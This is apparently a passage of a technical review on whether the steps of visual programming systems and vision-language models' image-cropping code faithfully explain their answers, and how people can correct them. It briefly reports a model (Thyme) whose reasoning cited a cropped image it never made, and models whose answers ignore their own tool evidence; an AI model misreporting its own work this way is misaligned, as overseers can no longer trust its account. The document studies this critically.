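| Graph-count, step supervision | 69.6% | 0.36 | 0.39 | 0.34 | 0.42 | 0.21 |
| Graph-count, both | 68.7% | 0.47 | 0.52 | 0.41 | 0.47 | 0.21 |
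| Highest attainable | – | 0.89 | 0.89 | 0.92 | 0.95 | 0.75 |

All three changes together lowered accuracy by 2.5 points. That loss is small for someone who needs to read the steps, but anyone who only wants answers has little reason to use a program here, because LXMERT scored 71.7% without any modules.

Some of the remaining errors are ordinary recognition failures. The best network's average step F1 was 0.71 for find[dogs], but 0.22 for a roll of toilet paper and 0.05 for a safety pin, both rare in the dataset. The relocate module often has to find small things such as tongues and spots. The step score doesn't distinguish a module that has learned the wrong job from one that does the right job badly. Better object recognition would help the second kind of module but not necessarily the first.

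High scores are possible on simple images. Mascharka, Tran and colleagues (2018), in *Transparency by Design*, built a module network for CLEVR's rendered shapes in which most modules pass on only a heatmap. They checked how often the center of a highlighted region fell on the right object, a looser test than matching boxes. Recall was 0.86, but precision was 0.41, mostly because the modules faintly highlighted the background. Sharper image features and a small penalty for unnecessary highlighting raised recall to 0.99 and precision to 0.98, and accuracy on CLEVR rose from 98.7% to 99.1%.

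Even these modules had not fully learned what their instructions mean. Mascharka and colleagues ran the test that had caused errors in NS-VQA, in which cubes and cylinders swap colors after training, and the network's chance of identifying a shape correctly fell from 0.90 to 0.22. In one image, the module for cubes missed a cyan cube and partly highlighted a brown cylinder, a problem that checking it only on familiar images would not have revealed.

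### The same problem in text

Subramanian and colleagues ran a parallel study on DROP, a dataset of questions about paragraphs, many of them summaries of football games. Each step spreads probability over the words of the paragraph. For 215 questions, annotators marked the phrases that each step should pick out. If a step gives the i-th correct phrase a total probability of pᵢ, its score is −Σ log pᵢ, so lower is better. When there is only one correct phrase, a step scores 0 if it puts all the probability on that phrase and 0.69 if it puts half there.

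Supervising the steps that find numbers and dates improved the overall score from 11.2 to 6.5 (lower is better). The labels came from simple rules instead of human annotators. Answer F1 also rose slightly, from 65.3 to 65.7. This measure gives partial credit for overlapping words and is separate from the F1 for boxes.

DROP's equivalent of the flexible counting module is an instruction called extract-answer, which goes straight from the paragraph to an answer. In networks trained without example programs, removing it improved the step score from 9.5 to 6.9 but lowered answer F1 from 63.5 to 60.8. Leaving out a useful instruction can also cause problems. For example, if there is no instruction for finding the largest number, find[touchdown] has to pick out the longest touchdown by itself.

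In *Paired Examples as Indirect Supervision in Latent Decision Models*, Gupta, Singh and colleagues (2021) improved the steps without labeling them. They paired questions whose programs share a step and penalized the network whenever the two programs got different results from it. For example, "What was the shortest field goal?" and "How many field goals were scored?" both need find[field goal]. On the DROP questions that their modules could handle, the step score, where lower is better, fell from 46.3 to 13.0, and answer F1 rose from 70.3 to 73.5.

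The step score depended on which questions were paired. In a smaller experiment with questions about the longest, the shortest and the number of events, the score started at 110.4 (lower is better). Linking only the "longest" and counting questions reduced it only slightly, to 99.2, because the network could avoid the penalty by returning the longest field goal every time. Adding the "shortest" questions ruled that out and reduced the score to 25.9.

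### Training from answers in 2025

Programs in the style of VisProg, which call existing vision models, have an advantage because those models can already detect objects and answer simple questions. Wan, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Visual Programming for Visual Reasoning via Probabilistic Graphs*, trained these models further using only the final answers. Normally, each step passes on a single choice, which blocks the training signal, so Wan and colleagues pass on the probabilities instead. To answer a question about an object, they add up the results for every box the detector proposes, weighting each by the probability that the box is the right one. With the question-answering model BLIP, accuracy rose from 51.0% to 54.7% on GQA and from 73.6% to 81.2% on NLVR2.

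One of their examples asks whether either a laptop or a chair is made of plastic. Before training, the model wrongly gave "yes" a probability of only 0.30 for the laptop, and afterward 0.99. But if a and b are the probabilities of "yes" for the laptop and the chair, the probability of a final "yes" is 1 − (1 − a)(1 − b). Training on the answer "yes" therefore raises both a and b, whichever object is plastic. The example with the pedestrian and the red light has the same ambiguity.

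VisProg blocks one of the shortcuts, since the question-answering model receives only a cropped image and a short question about it. Wan and colleagues inspected 100 examples from each dataset by hand and attributed most errors to the vision models and few to the programs. They didn't score the steps systematically, so the gains in accuracy don't show how much more reliable the steps became. *On the Faithfulness of Visual Thinking*, a 2025 paper on recent models that use images in their reasoning, finds that more faithful reasoning does not consistently bring higher accuracy.

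### Whether faithful steps help with new programs

If each module does its own job, it should still work when a person combines the modules in a new way. Subramanian and colleagues tested this on NLVR2 in three ways. They trained networks on programs of up to seven modules and tested them on longer ones. They trained on programs with at most one filter and tested on programs with two or more. They also kept filter and with-relation apart in training and combined them in the test. The more faithful networks did no better, and the least faithful one tended to do best.

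On DROP, the result was the opposite. The training questions asked for maximums and "greater than" comparisons, and the test questions asked for minimums and "less than". With correct programs, step supervision raised answer F1 from 32.3 to 78.3. Without supervision, find[touchdown] had probably learned to return only the longest touchdown, so taking the minimum gave the longest touchdown again. Gupta and colleagues also found that better steps helped with new kinds of program. Their method raised answer F1 from 42.1 to 54.7 on one set and from 59.7 to 71.5 on another.

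The text experiment is a cleaner test than the image experiment because only the supervision changed. The image networks also differed in how they counted and represented words. Even the most faithful image network had a step F1 of just 0.47, so longer programs gave its unreliable steps more chances to fail. The least faithful network could avoid this by relying mostly on its counting module. Reliable steps might therefore still help with images, despite this result.

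D'Amario, Sasaki and Boix (2021) found in *How Modular Should Neural Module Networks Be for Systematic Generalization?* that generalization on three image datasets also depends heavily on how finely a network is divided into modules, especially in the part that first encodes the image.

### The steps of the Meta Module Network

No one appears to have published step scores for ProTo, but Chen and colleagues did analyze the Meta Module Network, its closest relative, on GQA. Chen and colleagues report how often each type of instruction gave the correct result:

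| Instruction | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Relate | 44% |
| Select | 61% |
| Query, about an object | 61% |
| Filter | 67% |
| Verify | 74% |
| Choose | 79% |
| Exist | 88% |
| Or | 95% |
| And | 97% |

The program Select(table), Relate(on, apple), Query(color) uses three of the weakest instructions. If their errors were independent, all three steps would be correct in about 16% of such programs (0.61 × 0.44 × 0.61). Yet the network answers 44.89% of GQA's open questions correctly. Taken at face value, these figures mean that almost two-thirds of the correct answers followed at least one wrong step.

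The figures aren't strictly comparable, however. The step accuracies come from a small set of held-out validation examples, while the 44.89% comes from the test split, where open questions have programs of various lengths. The programs for most open questions end with Query, so the 61% accuracy on Query should be close to the network's accuracy on open questions. The gap between 61% and 44.89% suggests that the validation examples were easier or that Chen and colleagues scored Query differently.

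The step accuracies may also be too low, because the target keeps only one object even when an instruction should return several, so choosing another correct object counts as an error.

Errors are probably not independent either, since a blurry image can make every step fail. In the extreme case, the other two steps succeed whenever Relate does, so all three would be correct 44% of the time. That would be enough to account for nearly all the correct answers, but the true figure could be anywhere below 44%.

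The network can still answer correctly after a wrong step. It passes on hidden vectors instead of the selected box, so later steps can still get information about the right object even when another object ranks first. The expected object ranked first 59% of the time and was in the top two 73% of the time. The image features also reflect the whole English question, so the last step might find the apple without help from the earlier ones. Some answers are also easy to guess.

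Relate is the main concern for someone using the network. Its top choice was wrong more than half the time, so a correct answer about the color is weak evidence that the network found the apple on the table.

### Whether people can spot the failures

All these measurements need correct results to compare with, but an ordinary user has only the program, the image and whatever the steps display. Hu, Andreas and colleagues (2018), in *Explainable Neural Computation via Stack Neural Module Networks*, tested what people can learn from such displays.

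Hu and colleagues built Stack-NMN, a network that chooses a module for each step of a CLEVR question. It displays the module's name, the words it focuses on and a heatmap of the image. They trained one version on correct sequences of modules and another on answers alone. They compared both with MAC, which displays words and heatmaps but has no named modules.

Crowd workers rated how clear the steps were, from 1 to 4, on 200 examples per network. In a separate test, they looked at runs of each network without seeing its answer and judged whether each run had succeeded. The test used 100 correct and 100 failed runs per network, so guessing would be right half the time.

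| Network | Clarity | Success or failure judged correctly | CLEVR accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stack-NMN, trained on correct module sequences | 3.47 | 54.5% ± 6.9 | 96.5% |
| Stack-NMN, trained on answers alone | 3.33 | 62.5% ± 6.7 | 93.0% |
| MAC | 2.46 | 56.5% ± 6.9 | 98.9% |

People found the first version clearest, but their judgments of it were not distinguishable from chance, given the margin of error. They did clearly better than chance only on the second version. Hu and colleagues suspect that the first version had learned to imitate sensible-looking sequences of modules that did not reflect how it solved the problem. The same concern would apply to human-written programs, because the person supplies the sequence, which will look sensible whatever the modules do.

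The evidence for this explanation is weak. The two versions differ by 8 points, and the margin of error for that difference is almost 10. The networks also failed on different questions, and the failures that remain in a more accurate network may be harder to spot.

The clarity ratings are more decisive, as both versions of Stack-NMN scored about a point higher than MAC. But a high rating means only that people felt they understood the steps. Hu and colleagues didn't check whether the highlighted regions were correct, so it is unclear whether people overlooked visible mistakes or there were none to see. Showing people the NLVR2 steps that experts have marked as right or wrong would help distinguish these explanations.

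## People correcting programs that a machine wrote

Zhao and colleagues paid for about 24 minutes of work on each human-written program. Correcting a machine-written program might take less time. Someone who finds a mistake can change the program, the domain-specific language the machine writes in, or the request it started from. Most published tests involve changing the language or the request.

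### Finding a program from labeled images

Wüst, Stammer and colleagues (2025), in *Synthesizing Visual Concepts as Vision-Language Programs*, describe a system that starts from two small sets of images instead of a question. The positive images follow an unstated rule, and the negative images break it. The system looks for a program that returns yes for the first set and no for the second, then uses it to classify new images:

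1. A vision-language model looks at the example images and names the objects, properties and actions that seem relevant, such as "birthday cake", "candles" and "lit". These words become the vocabulary of the language.
2. The model describes each image separately, using only that vocabulary. For example, the instruction get_objects might return a cake, and candles with the property "colorful".
3. Software spends ten seconds searching for programs that combine simple checks on these descriptions, such as exists_object, with operators such as "and", "or" and "not". It keeps the program that classifies the most example images correctly.
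4. For a new image, the model writes another description, and fixed code runs the program on it.

The search favors words that are common in the positive images and rare in the negative ones. Each word has the weight

```
w = (p / P) × p / (p + n)
```

where P is the number of positive images, and p and n are the numbers of positive and negative images whose descriptions contain the word. The weights guide the search and break ties between equally accurate programs.

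In one task, the positive photographs show round things such as donuts, coins, clocks and wheels, and the negative ones show croissants, notebooks and other things that aren't round. There are six of each. When Wüst and colleagues asked the model Qwen3-VL for the rule directly, it suggested that the positive images show abundance, such as many copies of one object. It then classified both test images as positive, although one was negative. With the same model, the search found this program:

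```
exists_property(get_objects(IMG), round)
```

Suppose the model describes something as round in all six positive images and no negative ones. The weight of "round" is then 6/6 × 6/6 = 1, and the program classifies all 12 examples correctly. If "brown" appears in three positive and two negative descriptions, its weight is 3/6 × 3/5 = 0.3, and checking for it gets only seven of the 12 right. On a test image, the code looks for the word "round" in the description, so a notebook next to a round cup would count as positive if the description mentioned the round cup.

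This example comes from a dataset on which the system usually fails. Across its 60 tasks, Qwen3-VL scored 58.3% with the search and 55.8% without it, while guessing would score 50%. The search helped much more on CLEVR-Hans3, a set of CLEVR-style scenes with more complicated rules. Five models scored 46% to 50% when asked for a rule directly, and 66% to 86% with the search. They scored only 46% to 56% when given their own descriptions and asked for a rule, so most of the improvement came from the search.

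### Two edits to the language

Wüst and colleagues tried correcting the system on three tasks from CLEVR-Hans3, each with 20 example images and 20 test images. The rule for one task is that the scene contains a small metal cube and a small metal sphere.

They noticed that programs from the model InternVL3 rarely mentioned size. The model had put "small" and "large" in the vocabulary but often left them out of its descriptions, so the search couldn't use them reliably. Wüst and colleagues added four instructions that ask the model about size directly. One asks whether the image contains a given object, with a given property, that is small compared with the other objects. With a shortened name for that instruction, the search could now write:

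```
and(exists_small(IMG, cube, metal),
    exists_small(IMG, sphere, metal))
```

Accuracy rose to 96%, but it is unclear for which model. Wüst and colleagues describe inspecting programs from the 8-billion-parameter version of InternVL3, then credit the 96% to the 14-billion-parameter version. The caption of the results figure doesn't specify the model's size. The version that Wüst, Stammer and colleagues (2026) published at CVPR, a computer-vision conference, has the same discrepancy. The gain is similar either way, because the smaller model scored 74.4% before the edit and the larger one 73.3%.

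The second edit removed the words "red" and "gold" from the vocabulary. Some of Qwen3-VL's programs relied on these colors, which happened to correlate with the right answer in the example images but had nothing to do with the rule. In the supplement, Wüst and colleagues give one such shortcut for the cube-and-sphere task, "red object XOR not gold metallic cylinder", where XOR means that exactly one of the two conditions holds. It fits 19 of the 20 examples. Running the search again without the two words improved accuracy by 13.3%. If this means percentage points, accuracy rose from 66.1% to about 79.4%.

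In both cases, people changed the language and the machine wrote the new program. They had to know that size mattered or that two colors didn't, but not how to express the rule.

A machine can sometimes also suggest the change. Wüst and colleagues showed GPT-5 the language and ten images from a puzzle about triangles above circles, and asked for five new instructions. Its suggestions included "above" and "below", which let the search solve that puzzle and a similar one.

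### How far to trust the gains

The three tasks have only 60 test images in total, so a gain of 13.3 points is eight images. One task improving from 10 to 18 correct answers out of 20 would account for all of it. Wüst and colleagues also chose both edits after inspecting programs for these tasks, and they knew the correct rules. They didn't try the edited languages on new tasks or ask outside users to find the problems.

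Small technical changes also affect the scores. When the vision-language model always picked its most likely next word instead of sampling, Qwen3-VL's accuracy rose from 66.1% to 73.3% with no human edit. The same change lowered the smaller InternVL3 model's accuracy from 74.4% to 68.3%. The gain of about 22 points from the size instructions is well beyond this variation and is clearly explained by the missing size words, but the gain from removing colors is less certain.

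Removing any two properties might have helped, because fewer rules could then fit the examples by coincidence. Wüst and colleagues ask the model for ten objects and ten properties. An object check can name an object alone or with one or two properties, and a property check can name one or two properties. That makes 615 possible checks and about 189,000 pairs of checks joined with "and". A meaningless rule that returns yes half the time has about a 1 in 50,000 chance of fitting at least 19 of 20 examples, so a few of these pairs would probably fit by luck. With eight properties, the number of pairs falls to about 82,000. Removing two other irrelevant properties would have tested how much of the gain came from recognizing that red and gold were misleading.

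The rule about red objects and gold cylinders looks odd enough to make a reader suspicious, but other shortcuts look sensible. For photographs of people carrying surfboards, one program checked only whether anyone was holding something. With 100 example images instead of 20, the search found programs that included the surfboard, without human edits. Newer vision-language models probably describe images better than the 2025 models in these tests, but accurate descriptions don't prevent coincidences in a small set of examples. More examples or a person's knowledge would still help.

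### Revising learned concepts in Pix2Code

The same research group had tested similar edits on an earlier system. *Pix2Code* (Wüst, Stammer and colleagues, 2024) also searches for programs that separate positive from negative images, but it uses a trained detector instead of a vision-language model to list each object's position, shape, size, color and material. The search draws on a library that starts with basic instructions such as "forall" and "count". During training, the system adds pieces of program that it uses often. A neural network learns which instructions are likely to suit a task, so the search can try those first.

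The first edit dealt with a deliberately misleading task. The rule was that every object is metal and there is one cube, but every object in the example images was also cyan. The test images had various colors, and Pix2Code did poorly on them. Wüst and colleagues then removed the instructions for "color" and "cyan" from the library, along with every learned instruction that used them. Accuracy on this one task rose to 100%.

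The edit suits only that task. The same dataset includes the concept "all objects are cyan", which Pix2Code couldn't express without the removed instructions. A user would need to restore them before moving on.

Wüst and colleagues tested the second edit on tasks that all involve counting, which the training tasks didn't. Before the edit, Pix2Code scored 55.5%, compared with 62.2% for a neural network that doesn't write programs. Tasks for which the search finds no program count as 50% in Pix2Code's score. Accuracy was 65.7% on tasks where it found one, so it must have found programs for only about a third of them. After Wüst and colleagues added instructions for counting objects with each attribute, accuracy rose to nearly 90%. This is a large gain, but the people making the edit supplied the skill that had been left out of training.

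Reading a program can also reveal mistakes that testing misses, if the reader knows the intended concept. In one task, the concept was an image with three blue objects and at least one other object. Pix2Code's program checked only for more than two blue objects. It still classified every test image correctly, because none of the examples had three blue objects and nothing else.

The programs are hard to read, though. Even "all objects are cyan" becomes a set of nested functions. Wüst and colleagues had GPT-4 translate programs into English, and it correctly translated the blue-object program to mean that there are more than two blue objects. A user who relies on such translations also has to trust the translator. Wüst and colleagues report no test of whether outside users could find mistakes in the programs, with or without the translations.

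### Rewording the request in VisProg

Users can correct VisProg without editing code. VisProg runs a program that GPT-3 writes, and each step adds a picture of its inputs and outputs to a visual record. If a user asks it to replace one object with another, for example, the record shows which region the system selected before it changed the image. If that region is wrong, the user can reword the request, and GPT-3 writes a new program.

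Gupta and Kembhavi tested this on two kinds of task. In the first, VisProg had to find people or things in a photograph and label them using outside knowledge, such as the names of a show's main characters. In the second, it had to edit an image, for example by hiding a face or blurring the background.

| Task | Test set | Measure | Original requests | Reworded requests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Labeling | 100 requests, 46 images | F1 for finding the object | 80.6 | 84.9 |
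| Labeling | 100 requests, 46 images | F1 for finding and naming it | 63.7 | 75.7 |
| Image editing | 107 requests, 65 images | Edits judged correct | 59.8% | 66.4% |

F1 combines precision and recall, as in the NLVR2 step scores. Image editing improved by seven correct edits out of 107.

The changes in wording were small. "Kitchen appliance" was a better search term for the object detector than "item", and "most recent CEO of IBM" made it clearer which name GPT-3 should look up. Another fix used "table-merged", a category name from the model that divides the image into regions. A user would have to learn that name, so even a request in English can depend on knowing the system's vocabulary.

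Gupta and Kembhavi measured the improvement on the same images that had guided the rewording. If they reworded only the requests that had failed, the score could hardly have fallen. They also had no comparison group that saw only the final result. Someone who sees the wrong person's face hidden might reword the request just as well without the visual record. The results show that rewording helps, but not how much the visual record contributes.

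The record helped to locate faults. Gupta and Kembhavi inspected about 100 results for each kind of task and found that wrong programs were the largest source of error on GQA, affecting 16% of the samples. On NLVR2, which uses pairs of photographs, they estimated that a better question-answering model could raise accuracy by up to 24%. Rewording a request is more likely to help when the program is wrong than when a model misreads the image.

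### Editing reasoning in plain text

Language models can also write out their reasoning in ordinary sentences, which people can edit. *Vis-CoT* (Pather, Krasniqi and colleagues, 2025) displays each step of a model's reasoning as a box in a diagram. A user can flag a wrong step, "prune" it along with everything after it, or "graft" a new step onto an earlier one. The system then builds a new prompt from the accepted steps and the user's addition, and the model continues from there.

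In one example, a farmer has 15 cows and 23 chickens, sells six cows and buys eight more chickens. The model correctly counts 36 cow legs and 62 chicken legs, for a total of 98. It then adds two for the farmer and answers 100. The user deletes the step about the farmer and stops at 98. If the user had asked the model to continue, it could have written the deleted step again, whereas fixed code running an edited program would not restore it.

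Pather and colleagues report that accuracy on school math problems rose from 74.8% to 91.7% when people could edit the steps. They recruited 24 participants but don't give the group sizes, the number of problems per person or the results of any statistical test. A participant who can spot an arithmetic mistake can often work out the answer, so the gain may partly reflect the participants' own math skills. The study is weak evidence about how well people can steer a model this way.

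Editing the text also does not guarantee that the model's answer depends on it. Pather and colleagues acknowledge that written reasoning may not match the process that produced the answer. The model might follow a grafted step, or it might give the same answer it would have given without that step.

### What each kind of edit guarantees

| Edit | What is certain | What can still go wrong |
|---|---|---|
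| Remove a word from the language | New programs can't use that word | Another word may serve as the same shortcut |
| Add an instruction | The search can use it | The search may not choose it, or the vision model may answer it wrongly |
| Change the program directly | Fixed code runs the new logic | The descriptions of the image may be wrong |
| Reword the request | The program generator receives the new wording | It may write another wrong program |
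| Edit plain-text reasoning | The model receives the edited text | The model may ignore it or repeat the mistake |

Removing a word, such as "red", guarantees only that no program can check for it. The vision-language model still processes color, so if it tends to mistake red cylinders for cubes, a program that checks for cubes will depend on color without mentioning it. NS-VQA made this kind of mistake on CLEVR.

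Removing a property can also change the descriptions in ways the user didn't intend. The prompt for get_objects includes an example in which the model should leave out a table and a cup because none of the listed properties applies to them, even though both are visible and in the vocabulary. If "red" were the only listed property that applied to a cube, deleting the word could remove the cube from the description, and exists_object(cube) would return no. This is probably rare on CLEVR-Hans3, where most objects also have a listed size or material.

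An added instruction can make the system more accurate but harder to inspect. The descriptions from get_objects list each object with its properties, so a user can compare them with the image. The new size instructions return only yes or no. If the answer for a small metal cube is wrong, the user can't tell whether the model misjudged the size, the material or the shape. The user also has many more answers to check, since ten objects and ten properties allow up to 220 size questions about each image.

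When the system in Vision-Language Programs produces a description, correcting it has a direct effect, unlike correcting a step's readable output in ProTo, because the checks on objects and properties use only the written description. If the model describes a clock without calling it round, a person can add the word, and the program from the round-objects task will then return yes.

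## Code written by vision-language models, and whether answers rest on it

Since 2025, many vision-language models have written code that crops, marks or measures an image before they answer a question about it. Asked about the color of a small sign in a street photograph, a model might write this line of Python:

```
crop = image.crop((1200, 640, 1380, 790))
```

The numbers are the pixel coordinates of a region's left, top, right and bottom edges. After the code runs, the model receives the crop as a new image and either writes more code or answers.

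In their survey *Thinking with Images for Multimodal Reasoning*, Su, Xia and colleagues (2025) argue that the code a vision-language model writes is a "transparent, deterministic, and human-readable reasoning trace" that shows how the model solves a problem. Users can verify each line, debug the code and refine it. They consider this crucial for high-stakes uses.

How far this is true depends on what produces the final answer. Zhao, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond NL2Code*, distinguish two arrangements, where C is the program, I the image, Q the question and A the answer:

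```
A = Execute(C, I)               the program computes the answer
A = Model(Execute(C, I), Q)     the program prepares an image for the model
```

In VisProg, the program's output is the answer. When a model crops an image before answering, a neural network produces the answer in a final step that the code doesn't record. The model usually keeps the original image as well, and can answer from that. If a user corrects the crop coordinates in the code, the model will receive a different crop, but its answer may not depend on it.

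### Checking the crops

In *CodeV*, Hou, Xu and colleagues (2025) tested whether the crops show what the question is about. They began with DeepEyes and Pixel-Reasoner, two open models that had learned to crop through reinforcement learning. The questions came from V*, a benchmark that asks about small objects in high-resolution images.

Hou and colleagues had OpenAI's GPT-4o judge, one crop at a time, whether each crop clearly showed any object mentioned in the question. They counted a model's tool use as faithful if at least one crop did. Tool use was faithful in 57% of DeepEyes's correct answers and 43% of Pixel-Reasoner's.

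Hou and colleagues later added a third model (Thyme), their own model (CodeV), and two benchmarks with larger images. They report how often each model both answered correctly and made a relevant crop. The last three columns divide that rate by the model's accuracy to give the share of correct answers that came with a relevant crop.

| Model | Accuracy on V* | Correct answers with a relevant crop, V* | HRBench-4K | HRBench-8K |
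|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepEyes | 84.8% | 59% | 34% | 10% |
| Pixel-Reasoner | 79.6% | 43% | 29% | 11% |
| Thyme | 82.7% | 8% | 1% | 2% |
| CodeV | 84.8% | 80% | 44% | 19% |

(The 59% for DeepEyes differs slightly from the 57% in the first analysis.)

Thyme scores so low mainly because it rarely crops images. Fewer than 10% of its runs used a visual tool, and its written reasoning often referred to a "cropped image" that it had never made. In these cases the code is more informative than the model's explanation, because it shows that no crop took place.

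The measure is lenient in some ways. If the question is whether a dog is to the left of a bicycle, a crop showing only the dog would pass. GPT-4o's instructions also don't rule out a crop of almost the whole photograph.

An irrelevant crop also doesn't mean the model guessed. Hou and colleagues built CodeV from Qwen2.5-VL-7B, which answers 75.0% of V* questions correctly without tools, so the original image is often enough. They also suspect that models pick up clues from the answer options. In either case, the crop doesn't explain the answer. Similarly, the module networks in the 2020 faithfulness study often gave correct answers after selecting the wrong boxes.

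All four models have about 7 billion parameters and date from 2025, so these percentages are a poor guide to today's leading models.

### Rewarding relevant crops

Reinforcement learning that rewards only the final answer gives a model no reason to crop the right region. Hou and colleagues therefore added a reward for the crop itself. They first trained CodeV on 333,000 worked examples, then applied their method, Tool-Aware Policy Optimization, which scores each attempt at a question as

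```
R = λ_acc · r_acc + λ_tool · r_tool
```

Here r_acc measures whether the answer is correct, and r_tool is the average score of the attempt's code steps. A larger vision-language model scores these steps using the question and the code's output, such as a crop. It doesn't receive the code or CodeV's reasoning, so a persuasive explanation can't raise the score. The weight on correctness, λ_acc, is larger than the weight on r_tool.

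For each question, the method samples eight attempts and compares each one's reward with the group's average. Suppose correctness has a weight of 1 and crop relevance has a weight of 0.5. If all eight answers are correct but only four attempts include a relevant crop, those four receive 1.5 and the others receive 1, for an average of 1.25. Training then makes attempts with relevant crops more likely. If only correctness were rewarded, all eight would receive the same reward and training would not favor either kind.

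The scoring instructions discourage very large crops, in which the object is hard to see. The method also subtracts reward for obvious misuse, such as invalid coordinates or repeated crops that change nothing.

On V*, CodeV matched the accuracy of DeepEyes and made a relevant crop far more often. When Hou and colleagues trained the same starting model with a reward for correct answers only, it reached 82.7% on V* but increasingly reasoned in text alone. CodeV's extra reward therefore seems to give users a better record without lowering accuracy. The gain in relevant crops is unsurprising, though, because the reward and the test measure nearly the same thing, with different models as judges.

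A relevant crop might still play no part in the answer. Hou and colleagues tested this on V* by masking each image the code returned, replacing it with noise or an unrelated crop, or removing it. CodeV's written reasoning changed in 79% to 90% of cases, compared with 3% to 6% for DeepEyes. But its final answer changed in only 8% to 10% of cases, compared with 5% to 6% for DeepEyes and 1% to 4% for Pixel-Reasoner.

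Hou and colleagues conclude that CodeV relies on the output of its tools. The changes in its reasoning support this, but about nine in ten answers stayed the same without the evidence that supposedly led to them. CodeV often switched to reasoning in text or simply answered. The difference between CodeV and DeepEyes in how many answers changed could also be due to chance. Judging from the percentages, the test probably had about 190 questions, which would give a margin of error of about 5 points for that difference.

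### Images that models don't need but still trust

*See2Think* (Yan, Yan and colleagues, 2026) tested larger models by giving them false images that looked plausible. The models issued structured commands, such as highlighting a region or drawing a line between two points, rather than writing Python. Separate software carried out the commands and returned the edited image.

The test has 1,200 problems about diagrams, 3D scenes (including CLEVR images) and real-world situations. Yan and colleagues removed problems that a model could usually solve from a written description of the image. They ran each model in four settings:

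| Setting | GPT-5.5 | o3 | Gemini 3.5 Flash | Qwen3-VL-32B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reasoning in text only | 50.2% | 43.5% | 57.0% | 38.7% |
| Commands written but not carried out | 48.0% | 40.8% | 58.2% | 37.2% |
| Commands carried out | 44.6% | 43.8% | 56.2% | 35.7% |
| Corrupted image returned | 42.3% | 39.3% | 53.9% | 34.8% |

In the last setting, an image editor altered evidence relevant to the question, and the model was not told. Correctly edited images gave little or no benefit over text reasoning, and GPT-5.5 scored 5.6 points lower with them.

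The 3D scenes show most clearly that a model can depend on an image that doesn't help it. Averaged over the four models, accuracy was 63.4% with text reasoning, 63.6% with commands carried out and 50.0% with corrupted images. The correctly edited images added almost nothing, but corrupting them lowered accuracy by 13.6 points, even though the models still had the original.

This may also explain why CodeV's answers changed so little. A blank or noisy crop is obviously useless, so a model can fall back on the original image, whereas a plausible false image has no obvious flaw to prompt this.

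Yan and colleagues also had GPT-5.4 score one key step from each run on a scale of 0 to 1. The commands scored 0.96 to 0.99 for relevance to the question, but the returned images scored only 0.59 to 0.63 for matching the commands. A low image score could come from a fault in the drawing software or from coordinates that missed the intended object. Two human reviewers judged 70% of the image-matching scores fully reasonable and 93% at least partly reasonable, so the exact values are uncertain. But the gap is large enough that someone who read only the commands would approve nearly all of them and miss many of the failures.

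### Returning the program's own answer

The system in *VisualCoding* doesn't let the model reinterpret a program's result. Gemini 3.1 Pro uses labeled examples to write one reusable Python program for each family of tasks, such as a type of maze or jigsaw. The program returns an answer and some diagnostics, such as how strongly a pattern repeats.

The system uses these diagnostics to fit its rule for accepting answers, called the scope rule. Let cᵢ be 1 if the program is correct on training example i, and sᵢ be 1 if the answer is valid and the rule accepts it. The system looks for the rule that accepts the most examples while keeping precision above a minimum τ:

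```
maximize  Σ sᵢ
subject to  Σ sᵢcᵢ / Σ sᵢ ≥ τ   and   Σ sᵢ ≥ n_min
```

The second condition prevents a rule from qualifying on just a few examples. Suppose a program gets 15 of 20 examples right, and all five mistakes occur when the repeating pattern is weak. If two of the correct answers also have a weak pattern, a rule that requires a strong pattern accepts 13 answers, all of them correct.

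The system checks the rule by refitting it with one training task left out at a time. It uses a program only if the rule accepts at least half of the training examples, and it then freezes the program and the rule. For a new image, it returns the program's answer if that answer is valid and within scope. Otherwise, an ordinary tool-using model answers the question without receiving the program's result.

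The stored programs raised average accuracy with Gemini 3.1 Pro from 66.8% to 76.1% across four benchmarks with 2,960 test questions. Weaker models gained more, with accuracy rising from 43.4% to 68.6% for Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite and from 34.7% to 63.7% for GPT-5.4-mini. Much of that larger gain comes from the weaker models answering fewer questions themselves.

An ablation compared different ways of using the same programs with Gemini 3.1 Pro:

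| Use of the program | TIR-Bench | MIRA |
|---|---|---|
| No stored program | 62.9% | 37.2% |
| Model receives a written version of the procedure | 69.4% | 44.4% |
| Model can choose to run the program | 73.2% | 44.9% |
| Model receives the program's answer, then gives its own | 75.5% | 45.5% |
| System returns the program's answer | 76.3% | 47.1% |

The last two rows isolate the effect of letting the model give the final answer. Among the 339 affected questions on the two benchmarks, the model replaced 17 correct program answers with wrong ones and corrected five wrong ones. The effect on accuracy is small, but a user who reads a correct program can't assume that a model will report the program's result.

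Su and colleagues' claim is much closer to the truth when the system accepts a program's answer, because the code produced that answer and changing the code can change the answer for every later image. The exception is a program that itself calls a model. For example, one program for puzzles about circles and numbers measures the circles' areas in ordinary code but uses a model to read the characters.

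This approach also requires labeled examples from a known family of tasks, so it doesn't help with a one-off question about a photograph. *VisualCoding* doesn't test whether people can correct the programs. Anyone who corrected a program would also need to refit the scope rule, because the existing rule describes when the old version was reliable.

### Separating what the model saw from what it computed

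Even when a program determines the answer, misreadings of the image can be hidden in its code. To address this, *Vis2State* (Jin, Liu and Qian, 2026) has a vision-language model write down the facts a computation needs, called the state, before the computation runs. The model chooses which facts to include and also writes a program, `solve(state)`, which has no access to the image.

In one puzzle, a player has to push a box to a flag in as few pushes as possible. Without tools, the model put the flag in the wrong place, overlooked a wall and answered two. With Vis2State, it recorded the positions in a form like this:

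```
{
  "player": [4, 4],
  "box": [2, 3],
  "goal": [3, 4],
  "walls": [[1, 3], ...]
}
```

The program then searched through legal moves, checking before each push that the player could reach the side of the box it had to push from, and found the correct minimum of four. The model could have corrected a misread wall in the state and rerun the same program, or fixed a bug that let the player walk through walls without changing the state.

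To fill in the state, the model can crop the image, read pixel colors, show edges, or find areas of one color. It can return to the image after a program fails or gives an odd result.

Jin and colleagues tested the system on four puzzle benchmarks using DeepSeek V4.1 Flash. In the middle column, the model has the same inspection tools and can run code, but doesn't have to use a separate state.

| Benchmark | No tools | Inspection and code | Vis2State |
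|---|---|---|---|
| AlgoPuzzleVQA | 82.3% | 96.9% | 97.8% |
| VisualPuzzles | 61.6% | 73.5% | 75.0% |
| VisuLogic | 35.5% | 43.1% | 49.1% |
| PuzzleVQA | 85.2% | 91.7% | 93.3% |

Most of the improvement comes from the tools and the code. The separate state adds a clear 6 points on VisuLogic and less than 2 on the other benchmarks, while the model writes 1.7 to 2.8 times as much text. The main reason to use the separate state may therefore be that people can check it.

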